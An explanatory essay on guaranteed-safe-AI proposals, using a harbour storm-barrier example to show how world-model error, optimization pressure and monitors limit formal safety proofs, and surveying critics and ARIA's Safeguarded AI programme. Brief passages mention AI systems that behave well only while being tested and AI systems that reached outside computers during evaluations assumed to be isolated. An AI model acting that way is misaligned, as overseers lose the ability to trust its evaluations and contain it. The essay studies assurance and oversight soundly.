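Expert judgement is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. It has to cover whatever the model leaves out, and in an open system nobody can list all of that. The experts who widened the climate panel's range had worked on the models, so they may overlook what the models omit, and nobody can check their judgement until the end of the century. Some organisers of expert surveys reduce this problem by also asking questions whose answers they will soon know, and giving more weight to the experts who answer those well. A planner could use this method to ask how often surges will exceed the highest one her model can produce, and add the answer to the model's figures before she decides how high to build a wall.

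## What a proof about a world model establishes

A town that doubts its surge model can add a margin of safety by building a higher wall than the model calls for. Some AI researchers want something stronger, a mathematical proof that an AI system will not cause harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a family of proposals for producing such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful system. Testers can miss a rare failure, and a system that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought to try, but it establishes only what happens in a model of the world.

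### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that works out whether the system meets the specification in the world model and produces a proof or a bound that other people can check. "Verify" has its formal-methods meaning here, so verifying the system does not establish that the world model is true.

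Suppose an AI system controls a storm barrier at the harbour. Every ten minutes it reads the gauges and decides whether to open or close the gates. Its world model combines a surge model with a description of the gates, motors and gauges. The specification requires the water behind the barrier to stay below the quay, and the verifier tries to prove that the chance of a flood in the next week is below one in a million.

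In the formal version, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action from past observations and actions. The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a flood, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

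Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked as intended. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. They also rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and think that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where a tester knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains untested.

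### Two premises

The argument for safety then has this form:

1. In the world model M, the system meets the specification S.
2. M is adequate for this use.
3. Therefore S holds in the world.

The proof establishes only the first premise. That is still valuable, because without a proof the engineers would need about three million trials to support a bound of one in a million. But the step from M to the real harbour is an ordinary surrogative inference, and the second premise is an adequacy hypothesis in Parker's sense. The purpose is unusually demanding, because M must be good enough to support a bound on a very small probability. Nobody can derive the second premise from M, because the derivation would rely on M's own assumptions.

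Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee as relative to the world model. They require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the safe side where feasible. Anyone relying on the guarantee then needs evidence that the particular model meets this requirement.

### How small errors add up

One way to measure M's error is the total variation distance between its probability distribution and the real one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If M assigns a gate a 0.1 percent chance of jamming, the real chance is 0.3 percent, and M is otherwise accurate, the distance is 0.002.

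Suppose that from every state, and after every action, M's distribution for the next step is within a distance η of the real one. Imagine running M and the world side by side under the same policy. As long as they have agreed so far, we can pair their outcomes so that they also agree on the next step with a probability of at least 1 − η. The chance that they come apart at some point in T steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − η)^T, which is never more than Tη. A flood can happen in the world and not in M only if the two have come apart, so

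P(harm in the world) ≤ P(harm in M) + Tη.

A week of ten-minute decisions is about 1,000 steps. With a proved bound of one in a million, the guarantee for the real harbour is as follows:

| Largest error per step, η | Guaranteed limit on the chance of a flood |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 2 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.0000001 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | about 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the model's error makes the guarantee ten thousand times weaker than the proved bound. Improving the proved bound to one in a billion would still leave the guarantee at about 1 in 100. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation in a footnote. They write that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, we should believe that the real system will meet its specification for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For the same numbers, this lower bound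 is 99 percent.

The formula gives an upper limit, and the real chance of a flood may be far lower because most errors in a surge model are harmless. But the real chance can also come very close to the limit. Suppose M leaves out ships, and in one step out of 100,000 a ship hits the barrier and causes a flood. The chance of a flood within 1,000 steps is then very close to 1 percent. By the rule of three, engineers would need almost six years without a collision to show that collisions happen no more than once per 100,000 steps, and about 57,000 years to support an error of one in a billion per step.

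Total variation is also a strict measure. If M predicts a level of exactly 2.80 metres and the water rises to exactly 2.81, the distance between them is 1, the largest possible, even though the difference wouldn't matter to anyone on the quay. A modeller can avoid this by dividing water levels into broad bands. She then has to show that an error too small to change the band doesn't grow into a large one over many steps, as it can in the fish pond example.

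### Adequacy for a guarantee

An idealization that is harmless in a forecast can invalidate a claim about the worst case. Suppose a surge model's errors have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres and the barrier has a margin of 1.5 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the water will exceed the forecast by more than the margin about once in 3.5 million storms. But suppose the model handles one storm in a thousand badly, with errors typically three times as large. The overall standard deviation rises only to 30.1 centimetres, too little for a forecaster to notice. Yet the water now exceeds the margin about once in 21,000 storms, so a proof that assumed a normal distribution would understate the risk by a factor of nearly 170.

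*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) draws a related distinction between prediction and assurance. A learned model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. The engineers responsible for a self-driving car also need to know how its safety changes if visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades, which is a causal question. Once the car is on the road, they have to keep checking that the conditions they assumed still hold.

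Proving the bound in several models adds little if the models share an assumption. If ten surge models all leave out ships, ten proofs that the barrier is safe provide no evidence about collisions. Similarly, ten agreeing forecasts were weak evidence of a flood because they might have shared a faulty drag formula.

A proof may also depend on shielding, as Cartwright's nomological machines do. The proof that a program is secure usually assumes that a memory chip keeps what the program writes to it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the chip is no longer true. In 2026, AI systems also reached the computers of outside organisations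 during evaluations that their developers had wrongly assumed were isolated.

### Actions that look good because the model is wrong

An AI system that plans with a model chooses actions by the results the model predicts, so it tends to choose actions whose results will be worse than predicted. A weather forecaster does not have this problem, because errors in her model do not affect which storms occur.

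Suppose the barrier's controller compares 10,000 schedules for opening and closing the gates. All of them would lead to the same peak water level, but M's prediction for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The controller picks the schedule with the lowest predicted peak. On average, its real peak will be about 39 centimetres higher than M predicts, because the controller has picked the schedule whose peak M underestimates most. With 100 schedules, the difference would be 25 centimetres. A margin of 30 centimetres is enough for about 740 out of 741 schedules picked at random, but it is almost certainly too small for the one the controller picks.

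The controller doesn't need to be malicious or to know that M is wrong. A verifier that uses M will miss the problem because it has the same error. Checking the chosen schedule in a second model would help if that model's errors were unrelated to M's, but not if both models were too optimistic about the same schedules. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar warning about safety specifications. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when a system optimises strongly.

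The bound with Tη already allows for selection, because it requires M to be accurate after every action. But if engineers estimate η by comparing M with the records of human gate operators, they learn only how accurate M is for the schedules that people choose. The controller may choose schedules that no operator ever tried, and a more capable controller can search through more of them. The engineers therefore need tests that cover the controller's own choices, and new tests whenever they improve the controller.

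### Sets of models and conservative bounds

The proponents' main answer to model error is to avoid relying on a single model, so their formal definition lets a world model return a set of probability distributions. Engineers can use probabilities where they know the odds. Where they do not know them (economists call this Knightian uncertainty), they can include every possibility in the set and require the verifier to prove the bound for all of them. If the real harbour behaves like some member of the set, the proved bound holds there without any extra term for model error.

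For example, suppose the barrier fails only if both of its motors do, and each fails in at most one storm in 1,000. If the set includes only independent failures, the worst case is that the barrier fails in one storm in a million. If the engineers also include every way the failures could be linked, such as a power cut, the worst case rises to one in 1,000. To get back to one in a million, they have to exclude most of those links, and they need evidence about the power supply to justify doing so.

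Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using sets especially for people, because nobody can model human behaviour both accurately and in a form that others can inspect. The world model can allow each person a range of behaviours, and the verifier has to check them all. If the range for the barrier's night watchman includes opening the gates by hand in a storm, no policy is safe and the proof fails. If the engineers remove that behaviour from the range, the proof may succeed, but someone has to make sure the watchman can't open the gates by hand in a storm.

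Another suggestion is to learn a probability distribution over models from data, so that the bound reflects uncertainty about which model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that this will keep a learned world model from being confidently wrong in new situations. It can do so only for possibilities that at least one of the models includes. If none of them includes ships, more data will at best show that they all fit badly.

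A conservative bound can sometimes replace a forecast. Suppose a controller decides every ten minutes whether to close the flood gates, which take 30 minutes to close. The water may therefore rise for up to 40 minutes after it reaches the level that triggers closing. If it never rises by more than 2 centimetres a minute, it can rise at most 80 centimetres in that time. A controller that starts to close the gates whenever the water is within 80 centimetres of the top of the quay will then prevent a flood. Engineers can understand this proof quickly, and it doesn't need a surge model. They still have to test the closing time and the maximum rate of rise. A meteotsunami, a wave caused by a fast-moving jump in air pressure, can exceed that rate by raising the water in a harbour more than a metre within minutes.

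### Narrow domains and monitors

Proponents also suggest starting with tasks whose conditions people can describe and control. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a detailed specification for listed scenarios and a smaller set of safety rules for everything else. Proponents think the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because nobody knows how to specify formally what counts as safe in an open conversation. Restricting the domain makes the second premise easier to support, but it also requires testing that the system stays within the domain, and it excludes many of the uses that worry people most.

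Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor a system while it runs. If observations didn't match the world model, a simpler backup controller would take over and bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited time and requiring a new proof before it can continue.

Shortening the period does not remove the error by itself. With η at 0.00001, ten steps add only 0.0001 to the proved bound, but a hundred such periods in a row still add 0.01. The monitor reduces this addition if it detects departures from the model before they cause harm. If it detects 99 percent of them in time and the backup always works, the addition for 1,000 steps falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, which is still a hundred times the proved bound. Engineers have to test the monitor on departures that they can't list in advance, and it may miss a departure that doesn't affect the gauges, such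 as a crack in a gate.

A guarantee that holds under certain conditions is more useful to someone who can check those conditions, so it seems unfair to say, as some critics do, that planning for a monitor means admitting there is no guarantee. Planning for one does show that the guarantee depends on the quality of the monitor as well as on the proof.

### The critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in detail against such proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He says that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete symbolic rules for deriving what will happen. For example, engineers used formal methods to show that the software on the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to Dickson,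 about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

He also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model and that nobody could collect the model's starting data. To know whether a new virus is harmful, he says, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is equally doubtful. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he compares proposals for checking DNA to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

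A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he had attacked a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, a machine that provably cannot synthesise certain pathogens, and proving this does not require simulating a body. Other proponents have replied that a model can be correct without being precise. They argue that we could guarantee that a virus will not infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

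The reply succeeds against the demand for a complete simulation, because a conservative model can leave out nearly everything about the body and still support a true guarantee. But it can do so only if it covers every route to harm. A strand of DNA that codes for a poison could be dangerous without entering a human cell, so it would pass a test designed for viruses. Biologists have to judge whether the list of routes is complete, because a proof that starts from the list cannot establish this.

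Dalrymple and colleagues also give a more general reply to the worry that the world is too complex. They argue that any approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because an engineer who sees that M contains no ships can ask the harbour master about them. But the word "guaranteed" may mislead the public, much as Bredehoeft and Konikow feared "validated" would.

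The other reply is that an AI system dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans would need accurate predictions, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker because a plan requires a model that is accurate about only one course of action, while a guarantee requires one that is accurate about every course the system might take.

Specialists in dependable systems share some of this scepticism. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) agree that testing is insufficient when failures must be very rare, but they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They would rather trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler devices that engineers already know how to assure. At the harbour, this might be a float switch that closes the gates at a certain water level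 whatever the AI system decides. The switch would do much the same job as the backup controller that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, so the two sides disagree less about design than about what to call the result. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that many guards cannot be so simple. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, has to recognise other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning.

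### The programmes in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began in 2024 and is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple directed it at first and is now its technical adviser. It was originally meant to show that AI systems could do valuable work in the physical economy with mathematical safety guarantees, and so build support for letting powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

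ARIA has since narrowed the plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon. Ammann, the new director, reports in her May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million for that work went to mathematical tools instead. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

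ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and does not suggest that world models failed. Its theory work still pursues the wider aim. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on languages for conservative models of many kinds of system, and Ammann wants those languages to handle both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the 2024 proposal, founded the non-profit LawZero to do related work, building an AI system that monitors other AI systems. In September 2026 LawZero secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

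Whatever ARIA's reasons, the second premise is easier to support in cybersecurity than at a harbour. A program's code determines most of what the program does, so a model of the program leaves out much less than a model of the sea does. An earlier American programme, HACMS, put formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) into real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann reports that the components withstood sustained attack by a team hired to break them. The attack tested the second premise because the attackers could try anything the proofs had left out.

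She suggests that verification of climate and epidemic models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Both aquifer models would have passed a consistency test, although their predictions of when the chemical would reach the river differed by nine years.
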